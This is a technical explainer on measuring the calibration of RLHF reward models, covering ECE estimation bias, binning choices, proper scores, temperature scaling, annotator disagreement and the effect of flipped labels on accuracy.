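On a symmetrised test set, the whole curve can't lie below the diagonal, as it can for a spam filter that overestimates the chance of spam everywhere. If the curve has a point at a prediction of 80% and a frequency of 67%, it also has one at 20% and 33%. The diagram looks the same after half a turn around its centre, where both axes are at 50%, so a reader needs only the right half.

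Overconfidence makes the curve too flat, so it lies below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left. Underconfidence makes the curve too steep in the middle, giving it an S shape that lies above the diagonal on the right and below it on the left. The table shows the effect of doubling or halving all of a calibrated reward model's scores.

| Prediction | Observed frequency, scores doubled (overconfident) | Observed frequency, scores halved (underconfident) |
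|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1% |
| 20% | 33% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 67% | 94% |
| 90% | 75% | 99% |

In the left half of such a diagram, a frequency of 33% at a prediction of 20% shows overconfidence. The model gave the second response an 80% chance of being preferred, but it was preferred only 67% of the time, which is the same error as the one in the right half. People used to ordinary classifiers can misread it as excessive caution about the first response.

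*RewardUQ* includes reliability diagrams for reward models built on language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on the public UltraFeedback dataset and tested on RewardBench. All have an ECE below 0.1. The smaller models' predictions cluster around 50%, and those further from 50% are slightly overconfident. The colour of each bar shows how many predictions its bin contains, which makes the clustering visible. Standard reliability diagrams omit these counts, as Guo and colleagues point out, so readers can't tell whether a bar far from the diagonal represents 5 pairs or 500.

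### Diagrams with one half missing

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) train small reward models on comparisons between movements of simulated robots. Their code always stores the preferred movement second, so every label is 1. They say this is why their reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range.

A reliability diagram that covers only 50% to 100% is enough if it plots accuracy against confidence. It then shows over- and underconfidence in full, and the missing half would be a mirror image. If it instead plots the frequency of label 1 against the probability of the preferred item, the label is always 1 and every point sits at 100%, so the diagram shows how large the predictions are but not whether they are calibrated. Zhou and Biyik's diagrams probably plot accuracy against confidence, because a model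 that makes mistakes sometimes gives the preferred item less than 50%, and the other kind of diagram would then extend below 50%.

The number of bins is also ambiguous unless the range they cover is stated. Zhou and Biyik divide the range from 0% to 100% into ten bins, but confidence can fall only into the upper five. Software that divides the range from 50% to 100% into ten would use bins half as wide, and both results would appear as "ECE with 10 bins".

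Testing each pair in only one order can't show whether a model favors a position. A reward model that scores each response separately doesn't have this bias, since its probabilities for the two orders must add up to one. A language-model judge that reads both responses together may favor whichever comes second. If the preferred response is always second, this bias raises the judge's measured accuracy. Testing for it requires running the judge on both orders, because computing the second probability as 1 minus the first would assume the symmetry being tested.

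### Accuracy against margin

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., Anthropic, 2022) shows calibration by grouping test pairs by the margin between the higher- and lower-scoring response and plotting the accuracy in each group, without converting scores into probabilities. A perfectly calibrated model's accuracy would follow the logistic curve. The model is overconfident where its accuracy falls below the curve and underconfident where it rises above it. To get enough pairs for the plot, the team held out 35% of its data instead of the usual 5%. Its reward model for helpfulness followed the curve closely.

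Because the logistic function assigns one probability to each margin, the plot contains the same information as the right half of a reliability diagram, but with different spacing. Margins of 4 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 98.2% and 99.97%, which nearly coincide on a reliability diagram but are far apart on this plot. Reinforcement learning acts on the scores themselves, so it is useful to see where the tested margins end. Bai and colleagues trust their model's predicted win rates only for scores within the range they tested.

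If the log odds of being right are plotted against the margin, instead of the accuracy, a calibrated model's points fall on a straight line with a slope of 1. Doubling the model's scores halves the slope. Temperature scaling, which divides all margins by one constant, can correct any straight line through the origin, but not a curve, such as one from a model that is calibrated at small margins and overconfident at large ones.

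The logistic target makes sense only if the margins are meant to be Bradley–Terry margins. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) train the reward model in *WildReward* on users' reactions in chat logs, without preference pairs. Each reaction has a grade from 1 to 4, and the score is the expected grade. No margin can exceed 3, so the logistic function can't give a probability above about 95%. Nothing in the training makes a margin of 1 correspond to the 73% that the function gives. Peng and colleagues therefore convert margins to probabilities with Platt scaling. They fit $\sigma(a \cdot \text{margin} + b)$ on half of their test pairs and measure calibration on the other half.

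For preference pairs, the constant $b$ should be zero, since two responses with equal scores should each have a 50% chance of being preferred. Fitting on a symmetrised test set gives $b = 0$, which reduces the method to temperature scaling. If the chosen response always comes first, the fit fails because every label is 1, so increasing $b$ always improves the fit and pushes every prediction towards 100%.

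Peng and colleagues also plot the accuracy on pairs whose margin exceeds a threshold, along with the share of pairs that exceed it. This plot helps a developer decide which pairs to pass to a person or a stronger model. Peng and colleagues call a model well calibrated if its accuracy rises with its confidence, which is a weaker condition than the usual definition. A rising curve shows that larger margins are more reliable, but not that any probability is right, because doubling every score would stretch the plot's horizontal axis without changing any accuracy.

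### Zero error without information

A reward model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair. On a symmetrised test set the observed frequency is also 50%, so the model's ECE is zero. Best-of-N sampling with this model would pick responses at random, and a policy trained on its scores would learn nothing about preferences.

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback with some of the labels deliberately flipped. With 30% of the labels flipped, ECE on RewardBench fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because the predictions moved towards 50%, and the models kept most of their accuracy. As the share of flipped labels approached half, the predictions for all pairs collapsed to around 50%. A falling ECE can therefore accompany either better-scaled predictions or a loss of information, and reporting accuracy alongside it helps to distinguish them.

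Log loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the label, combine both aspects in one number. Neither needs a symmetrised test set, because a pair contributes the same amount in either order. If a model has confidence $c$ on every pair and accuracy $a$, its Brier score is

$$(c - a)^2 + a(1 - a).$$

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second shrinks as the accuracy moves away from 50%. The two kinds of metric can rank models differently. In one of Zhou and Biyik's robot tasks, their method had the lowest ECE of the five they compared, but an ensemble of networks had a lower Brier score.

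A model with 85% confidence and 75% accuracy has an ECE of 0.10, worse than the constant predictor's zero, but it has a better Brier score (0.20 against 0.25) and a better log loss (0.60 against 0.69). Dividing its margins by about 1.6 would lower its confidence to 75% and its ECE to zero. The constant predictor's margins are all zero, so rescaling cannot improve it.

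## Estimating calibration error from a finite test set

Binned ECE tends to be too high on small test sets, even for a perfectly calibrated reward model. Suppose such a model predicts about 75% for each of 2,000 pairs, and an evaluator sorts them into ten bins of 200. On average 150 predictions per bin are right, but one bin might have 144 and the next 157. The standard error of the observed frequency in a bin is

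$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} = 0.031.$$

ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so a bin that comes out 3 points too high doesn't cancel one that comes out 3 points too low. The average size of a normally distributed error is 0.80 times its standard deviation, so sampling noise alone produces an expected ECE of $0.80 \times 0.031$, or 0.024.

With $M$ equally full bins and $n$ pairs, a calibrated model with predictions near $p$ has an expected ECE of about $0.80\sqrt{p(1-p)M/n}$. For predictions near 75% this gives:

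| Pairs | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.069 |
| 2,000 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

Measured ECE exceeds true ECE by less as the true error grows, because noise rarely changes the sign of a large gap. If the model predicts 80% and is right 75% of the time, its true ECE is 0.05, and its measured ECE on 2,000 pairs in ten bins averages 0.051. If the true ECE is 0.02, the measured ECE averages 0.029, which is hard to distinguish from the average of 0.024 for a calibrated model.

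Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same pattern in simulations based on real image classifiers, with the worst bias for perfectly calibrated models. In their simulations, reliably detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500 the error had to exceed 10%. With 160 prompts, the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 is therefore much too small for a useful ECE.

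Storing every pair in both orders leaves the expected ECE at 0.024, because each bin below 50% mirrors one above it, including its noise.

### Choosing the bins

Using fewer bins reduces noise but allows real errors to cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin covers predictions from 70% to 80%. For half of its pairs the model predicts 72% and is right 77% of the time, and for the other half it predicts 78% and is right 73% of the time. Both averages are 75%, so the bin shows no gap, although every prediction is 5 points off.

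Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. For an image classifier they had already recalibrated, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as large. Binned ECE can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether sampling noise or cancellation within bins has the larger effect.

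Equal-width bins each cover the same range of probabilities, while equal-size bins each hold the same number of pairs. The choice matters when a reward model is confident about most pairs. If 1,600 of 2,000 predictions lie above 90%, five equal-width bins between 50% and 100% put all 1,600 in the top bin and leave 400 for the other four. Five equal-size bins hold 400 pairs each, so four of them cover the predictions above 90%. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-size bins for every binned estimator they tested. On a symmetrised test set, an even number of equal-size bins also puts a boundary at 50%, since half the rows lie on each side.

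The best number of bins grows with the test set. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number that minimises an upper bound on the bias. Roelofs and colleagues instead increase the number of equal-size bins for as long as the observed frequency keeps rising from each bin to the next. When they used this estimate to choose a recalibration method for each of ten image classifiers, they chose the best method seven times, compared with three times using standard binned ECE. Their rule assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which would be false for a reward model that gave its largest margins to long, wrong responses.

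### Correcting the bias

Meteorologists developed a correction that subtracts the expected noise from each bin. If bin $k$ has $n_k$ pairs, an average prediction $\bar p_k$ and an observed frequency $\bar y_k$, its contribution is

$$(\bar y_k - \bar p_k)^2 - \frac{\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)}{n_k-1}.$$

The second term estimates the squared gap that chance alone would produce. In the example with bins of 200, it is about 0.00094. If the squared gaps average 0.0016, the corrected value is 0.00066, and the correction lowers the square root from 0.040 to 0.026. The corrected value can be negative for a well-calibrated model, in which case evaluators usually report zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of examples this estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in proportion to the number of bins. The square root of the corrected value is a root mean square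 gap, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so the two are not interchangeable.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, do without bins. Their estimator for ordinary ECE rests on the formula

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(\hat p_i)\,(y_i - \hat p_i),$$

where $s$ is +1 at predictions that are too low and −1 at predictions that are too high. If an evaluator chooses one sign per bin, using the test labels themselves, the formula gives exactly the binned ECE. Every bin then contributes a positive amount, because the evaluator picked the sign that makes it positive. V-ECE learns the signs from some of the pairs and applies them to the rest, then rotates until every pair has served in both roles. For a calibrated model the learned signs have nothing to do with the noise in the remaining pairs, so the estimate averages zero.

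Wrongly learned signs can only lower the estimate, so on average V-ECE does not exceed the true error. Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on tasks with a known calibration error, and V-ECE was among the most accurate for every type of error they measured. V-ECE can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which ordinary ECE can't. With preference data, both copies of a pair should be in the same part of the split, as should all pairs from one conversation. Otherwise the method can learn from labels it will be tested on.

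Kernel estimators smooth the observed frequencies over nearby predictions. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) points out that this replaces the choice of bins with the choice of how widely to smooth. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the kernel estimator had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones.

Another difficulty is that a tiny change in predictions can sharply change ECE itself, not just an estimate of it. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly but predicts only 50.1% for each chosen response, its ECE is 0.499. If every prediction moves to exactly 50%, the ECE drops to zero. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) describes such jumps as an obstacle to estimating ECE from finite samples. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) instead measures how far predictions would have to move to become calibrated,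 which here is 0.1 percentage points. Binned ECE plus the average bin width is an upper limit on that distance. For a reward model, the jump in ECE is arguably useful, because a developer would want to know that the margins in the 50.1% case are far too small.

### Bootstrap intervals

The usual bootstrap works badly for binned ECE because each redrawn sample adds new noise to the noise already in the data. For the calibrated model with 2,000 pairs in ten bins, the measured ECE averages 0.024, and the ECE of the redrawn samples averages about 0.035. An interval that covers the middle 95% of the redrawn values will practically never include zero, even though the true ECE is zero.

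A simulation gives a better test of whether a model is miscalibrated at all. The evaluator keeps the model's predictions and draws artificial labels from them, so a pair with a prediction of 75% gets a label of 1 with probability 0.75. The predictions are perfectly calibrated for these labels, so repeating the draw a few thousand times shows how much ECE to expect from noise alone. In the example, 95% of the simulated values would fall below 0.035, so a measured ECE of 0.03 would not show that the model is miscalibrated.

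A confidence interval for the size of the calibration error is better based on a debiased estimate. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives one for the squared error, using the fact that a debiased estimator is approximately normal on large samples. Whichever method an evaluator uses, the unit to redraw or simulate is the pair, not the row. If pairs share a conversation, the unit for a bootstrap is the whole conversation.

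### Log loss and the Brier score

Log loss and the Brier score are averages over pairs, so they need no bins and have no upward bias. The methods used for accuracy also apply to them, including clustered standard errors and paired comparisons between models.

Both are proper scores, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by predicting the true probability. For a model whose confidence varies from pair to pair, the Brier score splits into three terms. Write $q(\hat p)$ for the observed frequency at prediction $\hat p$, and $\bar y$ for the share of labels equal to 1:

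$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - q(\hat p))^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(q(\hat p) - \bar y)^2\big]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Resolution measures how well the predictions separate pairs with different outcomes, so higher resolution lowers the score. On a symmetrised test set, exactly half the labels are 1, so the uncertainty term is always $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. A model that predicts 50% for every pair scores 0.25, and only resolution can lower the score below that.

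Suppose model A predicts 60% on half the pairs and is right on 60% of them. On the other half it predicts 95% and is right on 85%. Model B has the same overall accuracy, 72.5%, and predicts 72.5% on every pair.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| ECE | 0.050 | 0 |
| Calibration term | 0.005 | 0 |
| Resolution term | 0.066 | 0.051 |
| Brier score | 0.189 | 0.199 |
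| Log loss | 0.583 | 0.588 |

Model A has the worse ECE but the better Brier score, because it distinguishes easy pairs from hard ones. Its lead in log loss is much smaller, since log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a model prefers the rejected response by a margin of 10, the log loss for that pair is about 10, while the Brier score is at most 1. A few such pairs can dominate the log loss of a test set, so it helps to check the largest individual losses before comparing averages.

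The decomposition of the Brier score into calibration error, resolution and uncertainty is wrong if the chosen response always comes first. The total score is still correct, but every label is 1, so resolution and uncertainty are both zero and the entire score appears as calibration error.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

Berta and colleagues define calibration error for a proper score as the amount by which the best possible recalibration would lower it. Temperature scaling tries the simplest recalibration, with one constant. A developer proceeds as follows:

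1. Split the labelled pairs into a fitting set and a test set, keeping all pairs from one prompt or conversation together.
2. Compute the margin $m_i$ between the chosen and the rejected response for each pair in the fitting set.
3. Find the temperature $T$ that minimises the log loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\big(1 + e^{-m_i/T}\big)$.
4. Divide the margins in the test set by $T$, convert them to probabilities and measure calibration there.

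A reward model predicts that it is right on 73% of pairs with a margin of 1 and 95% of pairs with a margin of 3. If it is actually right on 62% and 82%, a temperature of 2 corrects both predictions. If it is right on 62% and 73%, no single temperature corrects both. With equal numbers of pairs at the two margins, the best compromise is $T = 2.8$, which gives predictions of 59% and 74%.

Platt scaling also fits the constant $b$, which adds sampling error. Suppose a developer fits both constants on 1,000 pairs, with the responses in each pair in random order and predictions near 75%. The standard error of $b$ is then about 0.07, and an error of that size moves the prediction for two equally good responses about 2 percentage points away from 50%. Fixing $b$ at zero removes this error.

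The reported ECE must be computed on pairs that were not used for fitting. Histogram binning, for example, replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin, so the ECE computed with the same bins on the fitting pairs is exactly zero, however poor the reward model. A single temperature can't adapt to noise nearly as well, but fitting it still moves the predictions towards the accuracy of one particular sample. With 1,000 fitting pairs, that accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 points, and this error shows up only on new pairs. In their image experiment, Kumar and colleagues used 20,000 examples to fit the scaling, another 5,000 to choose the bins and another 25,000 to measure the error.

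Held-out pairs from the same dataset test only whether the constants work on more data of that kind, and a temperature that suits one dataset may not suit another.

### Two published results

Peng and colleagues report an ECE of 2.76% for WildReward after Platt scaling, measured on the held-out half of the normal-difficulty pairs in RM-Bench. ArmoRM's ECE was 8.81%. If that half contained about 2,000 pairs in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have shown an ECE of around 2.4% from sampling noise, so WildReward's figure may include little real calibration error.

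WildReward's calibration error of 2.76% depends largely on the fitted constants. About half of its margins are below 0.2, where the logistic function alone would give a probability under 55%. Accuracy is 87% on the pairs with larger margins and 77% to 78% overall, which implies 67% to 70% on the pairs with small ones. Without scaling, the model would therefore have been badly underconfident. The 2.76% shows that a stretched logistic curve fits WildReward's margins, but it doesn't measure calibration on the original scale. The comparison with ArmoRM is fair only if ArmoRM also received its own fitted constants, which the description of the test doesn't specify.

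*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to give each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. An extra training step uses labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" to steer responses towards ratings 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. On RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter version had an ECE of 5.18% with ten bins, compared with 10.62% without the extra step and 26.72% for the general-purpose language model Qwen-2.5-32B.

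These figures appear to concern the quality of single responses rather than preferences between two. The test groups the ratings into the three tiers and compares them with labels that GPT-4o and people verified. The accuracies reported beside the ECEs support this reading, because the version without the extra step has 81.0% there but 91.3% in the paper's ordinary RewardBench results. The extra training step teaches the same three tiers, so some of the improvement comes from training on what the test measures.

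Computing a pairwise ECE from the ratings would also require deciding how to count ties. Two responses can receive the same rating, so their win probabilities add up to less than one. If each response is equally likely to receive any of the nine ratings, each wins 44% of the time and they tie 11% of the time.

| | WildReward | Ordinal model | Models in *RewardUQ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | Half of RM-Bench, normal difficulty | RewardBench | RewardBench |
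| Prediction | Preferred response | Quality tier | Preferred response |
| Constants fitted afterwards | Two | None reported | None reported |
| ECE | 2.8% | 5.2% | Below 10% |

Even the two RewardBench columns differ in procedure as well as in the prediction. *RewardUQ* computes ECE separately for each of four categories and averages the results, which increases the noise. Dividing 2,000 pairs into four categories of 500, with ten bins in each, raises the expected ECE of a calibrated model from 0.024 to 0.049. The table therefore can't show which reward model is best calibrated, because that would require evaluating all of them on the same test set with the same procedure.

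### What to report with an ECE

A reader needs the following to interpret an ECE or reproduce it:

- the test set, with the number of distinct pairs and of prompts or conversations
- the event predicted, and the formula that turns scores into probabilities
- whether the evaluator used both orders of each pair or compared confidence with accuracy
- the number of bins, the range they cover, and whether they have equal width or equal size
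- the type of error (absolute or squared), any bias correction, and any averaging over categories
- any fitted constants, and the data used to fit them
- the ECE that a calibrated model with the same predictions would show on average
- accuracy, and either log loss or the Brier score, on the same pairs

A report can give all of this in a few lines, as in this invented example: "ECE was 0.041 on 2,000 pairs from 1,400 prompts. We compared confidence with accuracy in ten equal-size bins between 50% and 100%. We computed probabilities by applying the logistic function to the reward margin divided by a single temperature, which we fitted on 1,000 pairs from other prompts. A calibrated model with the same predictions would have an average ECE of 0.022. Accuracy was 74.8% and log loss was 0.53."

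## Annotator disagreement and wrong labels

Annotators sometimes disagree because they want different things and sometimes because one of them has made a mistake, and the labels look the same in both cases. If 30 of 100 people prefer the shorter of two correct answers, a reward model should predict a 70% preference for the longer one. If the shorter answer instead contains an arithmetic error that those 30 people overlooked, a developer would want a prediction closer to 100%.

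Giving annotators more time and better tools removes mistakes but not disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), summarizing earlier work on annotation, attributes lasting disagreement to ambiguity, differing interpretations and differing values. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes mistakes to fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise in people, and to hallucination in AI judges. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although one click would have exposed the problem.

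Individual annotators are also inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares scores that the same person gave on similar prompts. In PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, the median annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more on over half of these prompt pairs. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, they differed by that much on about a third of pairs. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since the prompts were not identical.

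Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer A, and a fraction $e$ of labels record the opposite of what the annotator would have chosen with more care. The share of labels in favour of A is then $(1-2e)q + e$. With $q$ at 70% and $e$ at 10%, it is 66%. The share would be the same if 66% of people preferred A and nobody made mistakes, so telling the two cases apart requires carefully checking some of the pairs.

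### The accuracy ceiling

Most preference datasets have one label per pair. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, treat the annotator as a random draw from the population. If a share $q$ prefers A, a reward model that scores A higher matches the label with probability $q$, and one that scores B higher matches it with probability $1-q$. The best possible accuracy on a test set is therefore

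$$\text{ceiling} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(q,\,1-q)\big],$$

where the average runs over the pairs. If people split 95 to 5 on half the pairs and 60 to 40 on the other half, the ceiling is 77.5%. A model that reaches it picks the more popular response every time, and neither more data nor a larger network can improve its score.

The ceiling on accuracy rises if each label is a majority vote. For a pair on which annotators split 70 to 30, the ceiling is 70% with one annotator, 78% with three and 84% with five. Accuracy measured on majority labels is therefore not comparable with accuracy measured on single labels.

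Agreement rates give a rough idea of where the ceiling lies. Two randomly chosen annotators agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is only 58% for a 70–30 split, while a model that picks the majority's choice agrees with a random annotator 70% of the time. A reward model can thus agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If the average agreement rate is $a$, then

$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

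The ceiling equals the agreement rate $a$ if annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, and it reaches its upper limit if they split in the same proportion on every pair. For an agreement rate of 73%, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%.

Annotator disagreement doesn't rule out scores above 90% on RewardBench, because many of the benchmark's pairs contrast a correct answer with a wrong one. The labels for those pairs don't depend on one annotator's taste.

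### Reported agreement rates

Shen and colleagues cite early figures of 76% agreement with the collected preferences in OpenAI's work on summaries and 73% agreement between annotators for InstructGPT. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, on roughly 320 pairs. The formula above doesn't apply to that figure because the researchers and crowdworkers were different groups who may have wanted different things. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from crowdworkers' labels. This is consistent with the model having averaged out some of the crowdworkers' individual noise.

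*TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, reports agreement of nearly 80% between people on 300 samples, compared with the usual 60% to 75%. Language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but high agreement among AI judges may partly reflect shared biases, so it doesn't prove that the labels are correct. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues compared AI annotations with human-verified labels. Retrieving similar human-labelled pairs as examples raised agreement by 6 to 7 points over human-guided annotation without retrieval.

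Filtering out conflicting grades can make annotators appear to agree much more than they did. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Three to five people graded each pair from −3 to 3, but the team kept only the three grades that agreed best and dropped pairs on which even those differed by more than 2. Grades of 3, 2, 2, −1 and −3 would become 3, 2 and 2, hiding the fact that two of the five annotators preferred the other response. This filtering may be sensible for training, but in a test set it raises the maximum accuracy a reward model can reach above what the original labels would allow.

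Small panels cause a different problem. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, list the average share of votes that went to the more popular response in four datasets:

| Dataset | Annotators per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 people | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 people | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 10 reward models | 76% |
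| Reddit TL;DR | 7.6 people | 84% |

These shares can be misleading as accuracy ceilings because random votes also produce high majority shares. Four people flipping coins would have an average majority share of 69%, since a 2–2 split is less common than an uneven one, and three people would have 75%. By this measure, HelpSteer2 is hardly distinguishable from coin flips, and MultiPref is below them, probably because votes for a tie still count in the denominator. Only the two datasets with more votes per pair are clearly above chance.

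Estimates of the share of wrong labels vary even within one dataset. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspicious labels, which flagged 6% of UltraFeedback. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of 8,000 UltraFeedback labels. If that model is itself wrong on 10% of pairs, and its errors are unrelated to those in the labels, about 16% of the labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues' approach treats each response separately, so a good response that lost to a better one may look mislabelled. This could help explain why Cleanlab flagged 39% of Anthropic's dataset and 48% of a collection of Reddit comparisons.

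### Wrong labels in the test set

If a reward model is right on a share $a$ of pairs and a fraction $e$ of the test labels are flipped at random, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

If $a$ is 90% and a quarter of the labels are flipped, the model and the label are both right on 67.5% of pairs and both wrong on another 2.5%. The model matches the label in both cases, so it scores 70%, while a perfect model would score 75%.

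Randomly flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels leaves the order of two models unchanged but multiplies the accuracy gap between them by $1-2e$. With $e = 0.25$, models that are right on 90% and 88% of pairs would score 70% and 69%. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many pairs.

Wrong labels also distort calibration. If a random 25% of labels are wrong, a model that predicts 90% and is right 90% of the time agrees with the labels only 70% of the time, so its ECE on those pairs is 0.20. Temperature scaling can't fully correct this, because at any temperature the predictions approach 100% as the margin grows, while agreement with the labels levels off at 75%.

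An evaluator who knows the label error rate $e$ can calculate the true accuracy as $(\text{measured}-e)/(1-2e)$. This works only if label errors are independent of the model's errors. If annotators favour responses with broken links and the reward model has learned to do the same, its mistakes match the labels and count as correct, so the measured accuracy can be too high.

### Why errors cluster in close pairs

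Annotators disagree less when one response is much better than the other; few, for example, would prefer a rude, wrong answer to a polite, correct one. In the Bradley–Terry model, likewise, 38% of labels favour the lower-scoring response when the margin is 0.5, but only 5% do when it is 3. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 comparisons with labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless label even though no simulated annotator had made a mistake.

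Real annotators behave similarly. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators agreed less when the two responses were closer in quality. Pan and colleagues expect more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

Wrong labels lower measured accuracy less when they cluster on close pairs than when they are spread evenly. Suppose 80% of test pairs are clear and 20% are close, and a model gets all the clear pairs and half the close ones right. Its accuracy is 90%. If half the labels on the close pairs are wrong, 10% of all labels are wrong, yet the measured accuracy stays at 90%, because random labels match any choice half the time. The same number of errors spread evenly over all the pairs would lower it to 82%. In the clustered case, the correction formula would wrongly raise the model's accuracy from 90% to 100%.

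*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates this kind of noise for a related task, in which annotators judge which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. It raises the temperature in a Bradley–Terry model, which reverses many judgments when the strengths are similar but few when they differ greatly. The same kind of noise in ordinary preference labels would flatten the logistic curve but still let it approach 0 and 1, so a single temperature could fit the labels again.

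Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested the effect of small and large labelling errors in training data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, whose grades run from −3 to 3, with a loss that uses the grades. When they moved every grade by one step, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% on clean data. Replacing grades with random ones lowered accuracy to 80.4% with a quarter replaced, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters.

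### Flipping labels in the training set

Shen and colleagues had earlier run a simpler test on four datasets and four base models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They flipped the labels in an increasing share of the training pairs by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy changed little until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. The table gives each model's accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, as a percentage of its best accuracy.

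| Training data | OPT, 350M | TinyLlama, 1B | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2 Chat, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset, LMSYS is a set of chatbot comparisons by users, and SafeRLHF is a dataset about safety. The percentages of accuracy retained make the models look better than they are, because random guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that starts at 70% accuracy and retains 78.9% of it scores about 55%. Random guessing would score 50%, which is 71% of the original accuracy.

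Robustness doesn't increase with size. The base 7B model lost the most on three of the four datasets, while its chat version was about as robust as the small models. The chat version's training data included HH-RLHF, which may have helped it on that dataset.

Afsharrad and colleagues' result is roughly consistent with this. A random grade has the opposite sign three times in seven, so replacing 75% of the grades with random ones reverses about 32% of the labels and turns another 11% into ties. Their model kept 86% of its clean accuracy.

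Accuracy survives because flipped labels move a model's predictions towards 50% but not past it. If 30% of labels are flipped, a response that annotators prefer 90% of the time wins only $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.3 = 66\%$ of the training labels, and one that everybody prefers wins 70%. A model that fits these labels predicts 66% and 70%, which are still in the right order and above 50%. The order is lost only when half the labels are flipped, because every response then wins 50% of the time.

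The weaker signal makes learning slower. For close pairs, a label carries about $0.4^2 = 0.16$ times as much information as before, so the same precision takes about six times as many pairs. For clear preferences the loss is larger. On HH-RLHF, models trained on 10% to 25% of the pairs reached more than 95% of full accuracy, while models trained on all the pairs with 30% of labels flipped reached only 79% to 93% of it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* predicts the same long-run improvement from noisy labels as from clean ones, but only after more comparisons.

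Flipping labels at random leaves less signal if some were already wrong. If 20% were wrong, flipping 30% leaves a gap of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ between the shares of correct and wrong labels, instead of 0.4 if all had been correct. Shen and colleagues found that predictions collapsed towards 50% sooner for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other two datasets, and they suspect that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier. But models trained on LMSYS kept 92% to 95% of their accuracy, so a fast collapse in confidence doesn't imply a large loss of accuracy.

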